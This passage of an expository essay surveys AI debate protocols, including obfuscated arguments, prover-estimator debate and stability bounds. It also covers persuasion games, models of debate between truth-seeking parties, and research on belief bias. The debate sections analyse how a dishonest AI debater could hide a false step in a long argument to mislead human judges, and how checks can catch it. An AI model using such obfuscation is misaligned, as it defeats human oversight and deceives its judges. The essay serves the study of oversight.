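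Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. Suppose a 1,000-step argument fails only if at least 100 steps are false. If it does fail, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a false step. If a single false step can make the argument fail, the judge needs 990 checks for the same chance.

### Paying for errors in probabilities

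Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the written argument may be far too long if an AI system found its answer by shortcuts it learned in training. It suggests letting Bob set Alice a similar problem built around an answer he keeps secret. For instance, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which range contains a factor of the product. If she can't say, she probably didn't know that her claims about ranges were true. But this works only for some kinds of problem.

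In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a different method in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the parts of that subclaim until they reach a claim a person can judge directly.

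Alice says whether a probability Bob gave is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. The error is measured against Bob's own next estimates, except in the last round, when it is measured against a person's judgement. If Bob gives a subclaim 90% and then gives its parts probabilities that imply only 60%, Alice gains 0.3 on average for saying "too high". She also gets a small initial reward that depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is. Bob's score is the negative of hers, and the stakes rise each round.

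In a single round with the 1,000 steps, Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, so he gives each step a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice has to pick a step and say whether his probability is too low or too high. If she picks at random and says "too low", she gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the one case where it is false. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says "too high". She can gain on average only by locating the false step better than chance. Bob doesn't need to find it, as long as his probabilities reflect that he doesn't know where it is.

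In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result. Whatever strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can keep her from profiting by lying, on average over the questions, without needing vastly more computing power than she does. But the proof uses the true answers to construct this Bob, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so a real debate would spread the 1,000 steps over many rounds. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who had not written the preprint found and fixed the error.

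### Stability

Now suppose that Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still say that the conclusion is false because some step must be wrong, though he doesn't know which. He again gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can pick any of them, say "too low" and collect 0.001. This beats the average of zero that she would get by lying, but developers would have to run about 1,000 debates to see a lying Alice lose even once, so the debates would provide very little training signal.

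Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change the answer to the main claim is never more than ρ × ε. In the argument with 1,000 steps, a 0.1% chance of error at each step can be enough to guarantee that the conclusion is overturned, so ρ is 1,000. If ρ is 4 and Bob is certain that a true conclusion is false, he has to contradict himself or misstate the probability of at least one subclaim by 25 percentage points or more, and Alice can get him penalized for either.

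This condition matters for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice lies with an unstable argument, an honest Bob can still deny her a profit. But if she tells the truth and has only unstable arguments, a dishonest Bob can keep her reward too small to matter, and the developers lose a correct answer. The method rejects both sound and obfuscated long arguments that are unstable, so it doesn't solve the original problem of telling them apart. The safety guarantee also holds only on average, so Alice could still succeed with a lie on some questions.

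### The limit of splitting

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that works on the same kinds of argument and provides a guarantee for each question. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and everyone has agreed that a majority settles the matter. She lists 66 papers that she says support it. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false claim. He doesn't have to estimate any probabilities or know which papers fail to support the assumption.

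If Alice had claimed 50 papers instead of 66, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of catching it might be only 2%. The protocol therefore has a second rule, under which Alice loses if Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual subclaims.

Li and colleagues measure this delicacy by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A liar must falsify enough answers to overturn the conclusion, and she picks them at random so that the highest chance of any one answer being false is as low as possible. The sensitivity is one divided by that chance. With 1,000 steps that must all hold, she falsifies one at random, so the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the sensitivity is 1,000. With the 66 papers, she must falsify 17, so the chance is 26% and the sensitivity is about 3.9.

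The same number determines how well Bob can search, because the more thinly the liar can spread her falsehoods, the less likely his best random check is to find one. It is also the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. Bob should sometimes check some subclaims more often than others. If the conclusion also requires that the papers studied the right population, it fails whenever that one claim is false. The sensitivity then rises to 4.9, and Bob should check the population claim about one time in five.

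Alice may have to split a subclaim again before a person can judge it, and each level of splitting multiplies the number of debates needed to catch a false answer. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, Bob is guaranteed only a 1 in 4⁵ = 1,024 chance of catching a false answer in a single debate. About 5,000 debates on the same question would give him a 99% chance. That is still far less work than checking every claim at the bottom level, of which there would be 9.5 billion if each claim were split into 99 parts. But with ten levels, Bob would need more than a million debates for a reasonable chance of catching the lie, so even a stable argument can be too deep to check this way in practice.

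Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are d levels, Bob and the judge together need to consult human judgement about ρᵈ times, counting Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Whatever checks they plan, the liar can put the errors where they are least likely to look. This holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the complete argument.

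It assumes that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters and the judge can consult only by asking it questions. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit some structure in human judgement, or Bob's ability to solve the same subproblems as Alice. They don't yet have such a protocol, so new rules for splitting and checking won't be enough by themselves.

### Which real arguments are stable

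Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments that pool many uncertain pieces of evidence to be stable, as in empirical science and law. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step invalidates them. They suggest using software such as Lean, which checks formal proofs, for the mathematics and debate for the rest.

I doubt the division is this neat. A contract can depend on one clause, and an experiment can depend on a clean sample, a calibrated instrument and a correct analysis. Science gets much of its stability from repeating results by other methods, as with the different ways of measuring the speed of light that impressed Peirce. Suppose a result depends on 50 assumptions that must all hold, so its sensitivity is 50. If five methods with ten assumptions each give the same result, and any three are enough to establish it, a liar has to falsify an assumption in each of three methods,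 and the sensitivity falls to about 17.

Claims that something never happens are harder to make stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss an AI system that writes a large piece of software, and suggest that it should supply enough tests to make the code credible even if Bob doubts each of them. Such tests are reasonable evidence that the software usually works. But they could all miss a security hole that opens only for one rare input, and a single hole makes the claim "this program is secure" false.

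Many moral arguments are short enough for a judge to check every step, so there is less room to hide a false one. Longer moral arguments may be stable if they rest on many considerations. A case for a vaccination programme might cite lives saved, low cost, fairness to the poor and wide public consent, and survive the loss of any one of these. But someone who thinks a policy is wrong if it violates even one person's rights must establish separately for each person affected that the policy does not violate their rights. Li and colleagues also require the debaters to agree beforehand on how subclaims support a conclusion, but in ethics the debaters may disagree about this.

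## Whether selective use of true arguments misleads

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false by leaving out facts that hurt her case. Economists study this in persuasion games, in which informed parties choose what evidence to show a decision-maker. In the simplest versions, the parties can't lie, because the evidence is easy to check, but they can withhold it.

Suppose a car dealer has the results of five inspections and shows a buyer three passes. If the buyer knows that the dealer has all five results, she can infer that the car failed the other two, since he would have shown her any pass. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker who reasons like this, and knows which facts matter and what the adviser wants, may not need a second one. But a buyer who doesn't know about the other two inspections will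 overestimate the car's condition.

A rival who also has the results and wants the sale to fail can help even this buyer. Every fact that hurts the dealer helps the rival, so one of them always gains by revealing what the other hides. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica state that all the facts come out if, whatever they are, at least one party wants the decision maker to know them. Two dealers who would share the profit don't meet this condition, because both would hide the failing results. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and clever inference.

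### Five facts and not enough time

This argument assumes that the parties have time to present everything. Suppose five equally important facts bear on a question, three favouring A and two favouring B, and the right answer is the one most of them favour. If each advocate may show two facts, the judge sees a tie. If each may show three, A's advocate shows three but B's has only two to show, so the judge decides correctly.

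Each fact can favour either side, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, and 20 of them split three to two. If each advocate presents two facts, the judge sees a tie in all 20. If she guesses, she will be wrong in ten of the 32 cases on average, or 31%. She can't learn anything from what the advocates left out, because both ran out of time. The six-pixel limit gave the dishonest player a similar opportunity in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues.

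In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the debate rules that produce the fewest errors when the judge can hear only two of five facts in total. Both debaters know all five facts, but each can show only those that favour his own side.

Suppose first that only A's advocate speaks. If any two favourable facts are enough to win, she wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two favour A. The judge can reduce these errors by accepting only certain pairs. Say the facts are whether education has improved in Bangkok, Manila, Brussels, Cairo and Mexico City. The judge could require evidence of improvement in two cities in the Far East or two cities outside it. Any three of the five cities include such a pair, so an advocate who is right always wins. She wins wrongly only in the four cases where exactly two cities favour A and they form an acceptable pair, and no rule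 for a single speaker produces fewer errors.

If both advocates speak at once, with one fact each, the minimum rises to five errors, because in some cases the result depends on how well each guesses what the other will show. If B's advocate speaks second, it falls to three. This rule achieves it:

| A's advocate opens with fact | B's advocate wins only if he replies with fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
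| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose facts 1, 4 and 5 favour A. A's advocate opens with 5, which B's advocate could answer only with 1 or 4, but both favour A. If only 1 and 5 favour A, B's advocate can answer either opening. The rule gives the wrong verdict when the facts favouring A are only 1 and 2, only 3 and 4, or only 1, 3 and 5. Its error rate is 9%, compared with 31% when the judge sees up to four facts and counts them. Taking turns also does well in *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), which models how an organisation should consult people who have a stake in its decision. In that model, the only minimal procedure that is both efficient and robust to collusion is to consult people with opposed interests publicly, one after the other.

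Under the rule in the table, facts 1 and 3 don't answer each other, although all five facts carry equal weight. The judge can learn something from a reply about the facts that the speaker passed over. When B's advocate answers fact 1 with fact 3, the judge can infer that he didn't have fact 2.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine that an opponent had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok, and that they had evidence of improvement in four other capitals but time to present only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In a debate about television schedules, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer a point about Tuesday with one about Wednesday rather than Thursday. A debater who answers Bangkok with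 Brussels sounds like they are admitting that Manila supports the other side. The samples were small, and the students said only what they would find persuasive, so the answers don't show that real judges draw this inference or draw it correctly.

The table would also be hard to explain to a jury. Glazer and Rubinstein think real rules have to use categories that people already have. If the second speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East, the number of errors rises to seven, compared with four for one speaker and the same two categories. So a second speaker helps here only if the judge can use a rule that nobody would think of naturally.

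A better solution is to let the debaters make claims without proving them all. A's advocate names three facts that she says favour A, and B's advocate wins if he can show that one of them favours B. If A is right, she can name three facts that do favour A. If A is wrong, any three she names will include at least one that favours B. The judge therefore always decides correctly and needs to see proof of only one fact. With 1,001 facts, A's advocate would name 501, and one proof would still be enough.

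Glazer and Rubinstein mention this rule only in passing, because they wanted to study how one fact answers another. It resembles the AI debate protocols in which Bob picks one step of Alice's argument, and it has the same weakness, since B's advocate has to know which claim is false. The two sides must also agree beforehand on how much each fact counts.

### When evidence is costly to show or to hide

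Presenting evidence can take money as well as time. A company facing a lawsuit pays lawyers to find and redact documents, and it may have to reveal trade secrets. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advisers who may have evidence, which they can hide but not falsify. When neither showing nor hiding evidence has a cost, each adviser shows exactly what he would have shown alone, but this no longer holds when there is a cost.

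Suppose Ann wants the judge to believe a claim, and her evidence makes it 60% likely. If she says nothing, the judge will put it at 50%. Showing the evidence is worthwhile to her only if it raises the judge's belief by more than eight percentage points on average. It raises it by ten, so she shows it. Now add Ben, who wants the judge to reject the claim. Suppose that with Ben involved, there is a 50% chance that someone's evidence will settle the matter whatever Ann does. Her evidence then makes a difference only half the time, so it gains her five points on average, and she keeps it to herself. Whenever the matter isn't settled, the judge is worse off than she would have been with Ann alone.

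A penalty for hiding evidence has the opposite effect. Say Ann's evidence makes the claim only 40% likely, and she loses eight points if she hides it. On her own, she gains ten points by keeping the judge's belief at 50%, which is more than the penalty, so she hides the evidence. With Ben involved, hiding it gains her only five points on average, so she shows it. The American road safety regulator imposed such a penalty in 2015, when it fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

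Kartik and colleagues prove that a second adviser always helps the decision maker when hiding evidence is costly. When showing evidence is costly, the second adviser contributes some but discourages the first from contributing, which can leave the decision maker worse off even if the advisers want opposite verdicts. She can also end up worse off when showing evidence becomes somewhat less costly. Kartik and colleagues present these results as a caution to people who defend adversarial trials as a way to bring out information, but don't estimate how often the harm outweighs the benefit in real courts.

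### Debaters who want the truth but dislike changing their minds

In all these games the parties care only about the decision. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* instead models two people who want true beliefs for themselves. It uses Betz's model with two-premise arguments, so a debate about three sentences requires seven arguments to remove all seven false positions. In the basic version the debaters make only good arguments but differ in which ones they choose.

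A debater can use only premises she accepts, only premises her opponent accepts, at least one premise she rejects, or at least one premise her opponent rejects. Her conclusion can likewise be one she accepts, one her opponent accepts, one she rejects, or one her opponent rejects, which gives sixteen strategies. She can also refuse to debate, which ends the discussion for both debaters.

| Type | Strategies | Effect |
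|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 | Argues from one person's beliefs to a conclusion that the same person rejects, so that person must revise |
| Conservative | 6 | Uses one person's beliefs in a way that never forces that person to revise |
| Compromising | 6 | Combines both people's beliefs and sometimes forces a revision |
| Refusenik | 2, plus refusal | Never forces anyone to revise |

A debater's payoff is w × v − d, where v is the number of true beliefs she holds at the end, d is the number of times she changed her mind about a sentence, and w is how much she cares about truth. The debater in the earlier three-sentence example changed her mind four times to go from one true belief to three, so the debate left her better off only if w was above 2. An ideal partner would first have ruled out every false position except her own and then refuted hers, so that she reached the truth with two changes.

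With three sentences, a debate can be in any of 2,816 states, each consisting of the surviving positions and the two debaters' places among them. That is few enough to calculate the average result of every pair of strategies exactly. Four sentences give about 2.5 million states, so the analysis of larger debates estimates these averages from at least 200,000 simulations per pair. It then finds the equilibria, the pairs of strategies where neither debater could do better by switching alone. If there are several, it picks the one with the most accurate beliefs, so any bias from this choice favors debate.

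When the debaters care little about truth, both refuse to debate, so they remain right about half of the sentences on average, as they were at the start. When they care a great deal, better equilibria exist, but mutual refusal is still an equilibrium because a debater whose partner won't talk can't change anything. If the debate is also short, the best equilibrium has both debaters arguing against their own positions. This pair of strategies is the most truth-conducive for error-free debates of almost any length.

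In somewhat longer debates, or when debaters care slightly less about truth, one debater starts to free-ride. She argues from what she believes to conclusions that her partner accepts, while he keeps testing his own beliefs. She then has to change her mind only when she rejects the conclusion herself, and she still benefits from the false positions he eliminates. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck in the snow who would each prefer that the other dig, but would rather dig than stay there. Group accuracy falls a little, but at w = 4.5, with an 80% chance that the debate continues at each turn, this arrangement gives the debaters the highest combined payoff.

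### Bad arguments and mixed motives

The model's error parameter, α, determines how often debaters make bad arguments. When a debater has both good and bad arguments, α is the weight of the bad ones relative to the good ones. If she has only bad ones, she makes one with probability α and otherwise passes.

Bold debaters suffer most from these errors in a long debate because they keep testing their own beliefs after reaching the truth, when they have no good arguments left. If the error rate α is 10%, a bold debater who has reached the truth has a 65% chance of arguing herself out of it within ten of her own turns. Debaters using other strategies are often protected because they reach a stalemate first. As errors become more common, refusing to debate becomes the equilibrium over much of the range, and debaters need to care more about truth before they will risk debating.

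Surprisingly, groups can become less accurate when their members care more about truth. This happens on the border between refusing and debating, where no fixed pair of strategies is an equilibrium and the debaters choose at random between several. Each must randomise with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between her options.

A smaller game shows how this can lower accuracy. Ann can engage or hold back, and Ben can argue helpfully or evasively. If Ann engages, she has to change her mind twice, and she gains one more true belief only if Ben is helpful. Being helpful requires Ben to change his mind once. He gains one true belief if he is helpful, if Ann engages, or both. If Ben is helpful, Ann should engage, but if she engages, he should be evasive. If he is evasive, she should hold back, and then he should be helpful.

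They reach an equilibrium only if each chooses at random between their options. Ann is indifferent when Ben is helpful with probability 2/w, and Ben is indifferent when Ann engages with probability 1 − 1/w. If w is 3, both probabilities are two thirds, and together they gain 1.33 true beliefs on average. If w is 6, Ann engages 83% of the time, but Ben is helpful only 33% of the time, and the average total falls to 1.17. If Ben were helpful any more often, Ann would always engage, and he would have no reason to help.

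This finding is probably the least realistic, because it requires debaters to adjust their behaviour precisely to each other's motives. The free-riding result requires only that people notice when someone else is doing the work. Both results apply to part of the range. Debaters who care enough about truth do best by testing their own beliefs, at least in short debates without errors.

### Groups whose members want different things

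*Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) simulated groups of six people arguing over three options, where the best option differs between members. Option A is best for three of them and worst for the other three, B is the reverse, and C is second best for everyone. Each group has 90 arguments, 30 for each option, randomly divided among the members at the start. People add up the arguments they have heard and favour the option with the highest total.

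"Advocates" mostly argue for whatever they currently favour. "Diplomats" do the same but never argue for the option that their listener likes least. The simulation ends when everyone favours the same option or when agreement has become impossible. Stein and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each combination of style and stakes:

| Argument style | Groups that agreed, small conflict of interest | Groups that agreed, large conflict of interest |
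|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

Every one of these agreements depends on a mistake, because people who had heard all the arguments would disagree. Yet nobody in the model says anything false. In the groups with a large conflict, the arguments for A are worth 1.6 in total to the people A suits, and those for C are worth 1.0. Someone who has heard half of the arguments for A and 90% of those for C will value A at about 0.8 and C at about 0.9, and so favour the wrong option.

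Diplomats produce this kind of mistake when the conflict is large. Most members then know from the start which option suits them, so diplomats from opposite camps avoid A and B and tell each other about C. Advocates only harden the division. When the conflict is small, members' first impressions are mostly chance. If several members favour A, advocates quickly persuade the others, including those for whom it is the worst option. Diplomats don't, because some members will dislike whichever option is ahead, and no diplomat will argue for it to them.

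The pattern was similar when four or five votes out of six were enough for a decision, and mixed groups mostly fell between the two extremes. Stein and colleagues don't say which outcome is better, since a group facing a flood may prefer a mistaken agreement to no agreement. Their simulated people also take every argument at face value, whereas a more suspicious listener might ask why nobody had mentioned A for so long.

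### Where the recommendations conflict

The persuasion games support using opponents with opposite goals, whereas in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* the best equilibrium has people attacking their own views, which no advocate would do. These results conflict less than they seem to, because when the debaters care a great deal about truth, the pair does just as well if each attacks the other's position. Each holds back because the opponent would get the benefit. Rewarding debaters for refuting their opponents could give them a reason to attack, though in AI training it might also encourage arguments that merely look good.

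The models' implications conflict more seriously over how long a debate should last. In the five-fact example the judge needs more time, but when bad arguments go undetected, a longer debate can take people further from the truth. So a debate should run longer if the judge can check each piece of evidence, and stop sooner if she can't. Having one side list its claims and the other refute one of them avoids much of this conflict, because a single check then covers all the facts.

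The models also differ on how a judge should treat silence. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule treats a missing reply as an admission, which is reasonable if both debaters know every fact and can present any of them for free. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, an adviser may be silent because he has no evidence or can't afford to present it. Under those conditions, a judge who treated silence as an admission would punish a poor litigant with a good case. A penalty for hiding evidence is safer if it applies only when somebody later proves that the evidence existed.

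In groups with conflicting interests, a mediator who wants agreement should encourage diplomacy when members already know their own interests and advocacy when they don't. A mediator who wants members to find out what suits them should do the reverse.

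## How prior belief affects the judging of arguments

A judge who has heard every relevant fact may still decide wrongly, because her existing beliefs affect how good an argument seems to her. Psychologists have studied this mostly with arguments that have two premises and a conclusion, and whose validity can be determined by logic.

Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be. Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, but the argument is valid. The same premises do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises could still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. But everyone knows that other things are addictive, so this invalid argument looks better than the valid one. People who accept it for that reason show belief bias.

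Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave arguments like these to students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most students read the premises in a short passage written like a newspaper article. They had to assume everything in it was true and decide whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often they said it did.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
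|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

When logic and belief conflicted, the students were right 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments, below the 50% expected from guessing. Logic still affected their answers, because they accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable. Showing only the premises, without the newspaper passage, made no detectable difference.

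Evans and colleagues also recorded how the students explained their answers. For the valid but unbelievable arguments in the second experiment, 24 of the 25 explanations that mentioned both premises came with the right answer, compared with five of the 23 other explanations. Attending to the premises may protect people from belief bias, but some students may instead have answered by instinct and made up their explanations afterwards. The pattern was weaker in the third experiment.

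Much of belief bias is excessive doubt rather than gullibility. *Necessity, possibility and belief* compared believable and unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones, and found that people were markedly more likely to reject the unbelievable ones and somewhat more likely to accept the believable ones.

### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold

In the third experiment, the students' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, and 47 points higher when it was not. One natural explanation is that people readily accept conclusions they already believe and reason carefully only about the others. Most theories of belief bias included a similar explanation for almost three decades.

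Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit objected in 2010 that the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments is a poor measure of reasoning. Suppose a judge finds valid arguments more convincing than invalid ones by an average of one standard deviation. If she sets her threshold for saying "valid" halfway between the two averages, she accepts 69% of the valid arguments and 31% of the invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. Now suppose she lowers her threshold by one standard deviation whenever the conclusion is believable. For those arguments, she accepts 93% of the valid ones and 69% of the invalid ones. The gap shrinks to 24 points, although she is as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones as before. Dube, Rotello and Heit concluded that belief changes only the threshold.

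A lower threshold doesn't fully explain the 1983 results. In the third experiment, students separated valid from invalid arguments by about 0.9 standard deviations when the conclusion was believable and 1.6 when it was not, calculated by the same method. But this calculation pools the answers of 32 people who may have reasoned differently, which can distort the estimates.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, allowing for differences between people, arguments and studies. The team included researchers from both sides of the dispute. They found that people told valid arguments from invalid ones almost equally well whether or not the conclusions were believable. Given one valid and one invalid argument that were equally believable, a typical participant would pick the valid one about 73%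 of the time if the conclusions were believable and 75% if they were not. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, reached the same result with a different method. Besides showing each person both kinds of conclusion, they ran an experiment in which one group saw only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. Again, people needed less evidence to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

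People differ in ways these averages don't show. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed one large study whose participants had also answered three trick questions. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. Many people say 5 days, but the answer is 100, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget. The 111 participants who got at least one trick question right were clearly better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions (1.38 standard deviations) than arguments with believable ones (0.91). The 71 who got none right were poor at both, and if anything slightly worse with unbelievable conclusions. So the old explanation seems to hold for careful reasoners, who check an argument harder when they don't believe its conclusion. Everyone else mostly just accepts arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion.

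### Wanting a claim to be true

When people have a stake in a conclusion, they may judge evidence by what they want to be true, which is called motivated evaluation. They have such a stake in whether their politics are right, but not in whether all addictive things are cigarettes. Motivated evaluation can look just like belief bias, because people usually believe what they want to be true.

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on this effect. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For some students, the experimenters swapped the two studies' methods, so neither finding had the better method overall. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted, and both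 reported holding that view more strongly at the end.

In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published similar results on gun control and affirmative action. They asked students to be even-handed, but the students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The students also spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly to find fault with them. When they could choose what to read, they preferred sources on their own side. Views became more extreme mainly among students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly at the start.

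Later experiments have supported the finding of biased ratings better than the finding of polarisation. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the death penalty experiment in 1993 and again found that students favoured the study that supported their own view. Some students said that their views had hardened, but measurements before and after didn't show it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides moved, on average, in the direction of the evidence they read, with no sign of a backlash. A judge may therefore criticise an argument and still move towards its conclusion.

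It is also unclear how much of this is motivated. Supporters of the death penalty already believed that it deters murder, so they had reason to doubt a study that found otherwise, whether or not they cared about the answer. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this objection to the whole literature in 2020. To show motivation, an experimenter would have to change what people want without changing what they believe, and few experiments do this.

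### Political arguments of ordinary length

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, recently tested arguments closer to those in a real debate. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises their three experiments, which were published in *Cognition*. Americans said how strongly they believed claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and rated short arguments about them. Good arguments gave statistics or causes, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but in the first experiment, an argument's agreement with their beliefs affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. The result was the same in the second experiment, even though people rated the arguments before stating their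 beliefs.

The third experiment has the clearest result. For each topic, the experimenters arranged nearly the same sentences, some for the claim and some against it, into two arguments with opposite conclusions. Neither version made much sense. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

The figure of three times needs more caution, because it depends on how bad the bad arguments are and how far apart people's beliefs are. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 152 people. On a six-point scale, people rated good arguments 0.79 points above self-contradictory ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. Ratings were 1.95 points higher among people who believed a conclusion most strongly than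 among those who disbelieved it most strongly. Between people just either side of neutral, the difference was only about 0.65 points, less than the difference between a good argument and a self-contradictory one.

It is not settled why belief has this effect. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that an argument that fits people's beliefs might bring supporting facts to mind, which they would then credit to the argument. If so, people should tend to "remember" statements that fit their beliefs but that they had never read. In a surprise memory test of 112 people, belief affected memory only for some arguments, apparently when the test was hard. Here too, the findings depend on the choice of statistics. The usual analysis finds that belief raises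 ratings of good and bad arguments about equally. But *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) used signal detection, the method behind the threshold theory, and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad.

### When doubting an argument is rational

These findings don't show that the judges were irrational. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that prior belief should affect how people evaluate everyday arguments, where nobody asks them to assume the premises are true.

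An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Its conclusion must then be true, so no argument for a false claim is sound. Suppose that half of the arguments a judge hears for true claims are sound. If she thinks a claim is 90% likely, an argument for it has a 45% chance of being sound before she has looked at it. If she thinks the claim is 2% likely, the chance is 1%. She examines both arguments and finds no flaw in either, but she knows that she misses the flaw in one unsound argument out of five. By Bayes's rule, she should be 80% confident that the argument for the likely claim is sound and only 5% confident that the other is. She is right to trust the first argument much more, even though she checked both with the same care and skill.

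However, this defence doesn't apply to the Plymouth students, who had been told to assume the premises and judge only what followed from them. Whether cigarettes are addictive has no bearing on what follows. The defence also does little to justify rating a jumble of sentences higher because of its conclusion, if the question was how well the sentences support that conclusion.

It also doesn't allow the judge to ignore an argument altogether. In the example, an argument for a true claim passes her check 60% of the time and an argument for a false one 20% of the time. An argument that passes should therefore triple the odds of its claim, which raises the unlikely claim from 2% to about 6%. Five independent arguments that all pass should raise it to 83%. If she instead dismisses each argument because it supports an unlikely claim, she uses her prior belief twice, as her starting point and as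 a reason to discard the evidence, and she stays at 2% however many arguments pass.

The same calculation explains why Bayesians with different priors should normally shift their beliefs in the same direction, as the people in Guess and Coppock's surveys did. The main exception is when a judge thinks the source is so unreliable that its support counts against a claim, as in the earlier example of Ann and Ben.

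The starting figure of 2% also needs evidence behind it. A doctor who doubts a miracle cure has seen many of them fail. A judge who absorbed her opinion from friends lacks that kind of evidence, and she can follow Bayes's rule perfectly and still be wrong for a long time. Her prior deserves the least weight when the debaters know much more than she does, as in AI debate.

### Lazy with our own arguments, demanding with other people's

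The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that psychologists have been testing reasoning in the wrong setting. They argued in 2011, and at greater length in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. On their account, a person arguing for her own view has little need to look for its flaws, since her listeners will do that. She offers the first reason that comes to mind and improves it only if someone objects. She is much harder to satisfy as a listener, because accepting a bad argument could harm her.

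Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this in 2016. People solved reasoning problems and gave their reasons. Later they saw an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and decided whether to change their minds. For one problem, the experimenters secretly presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's. About half of the participants noticed. Of those who didn't, more than half rejected the argument they had found good enough a few minutes earlier. They were also more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

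If people are better at criticising arguments than at making their own, groups should do well where individuals do badly. A standard test uses four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with an A has a 3 on its back. The right answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 3, even though the 3 can't break the rule whatever is behind it.

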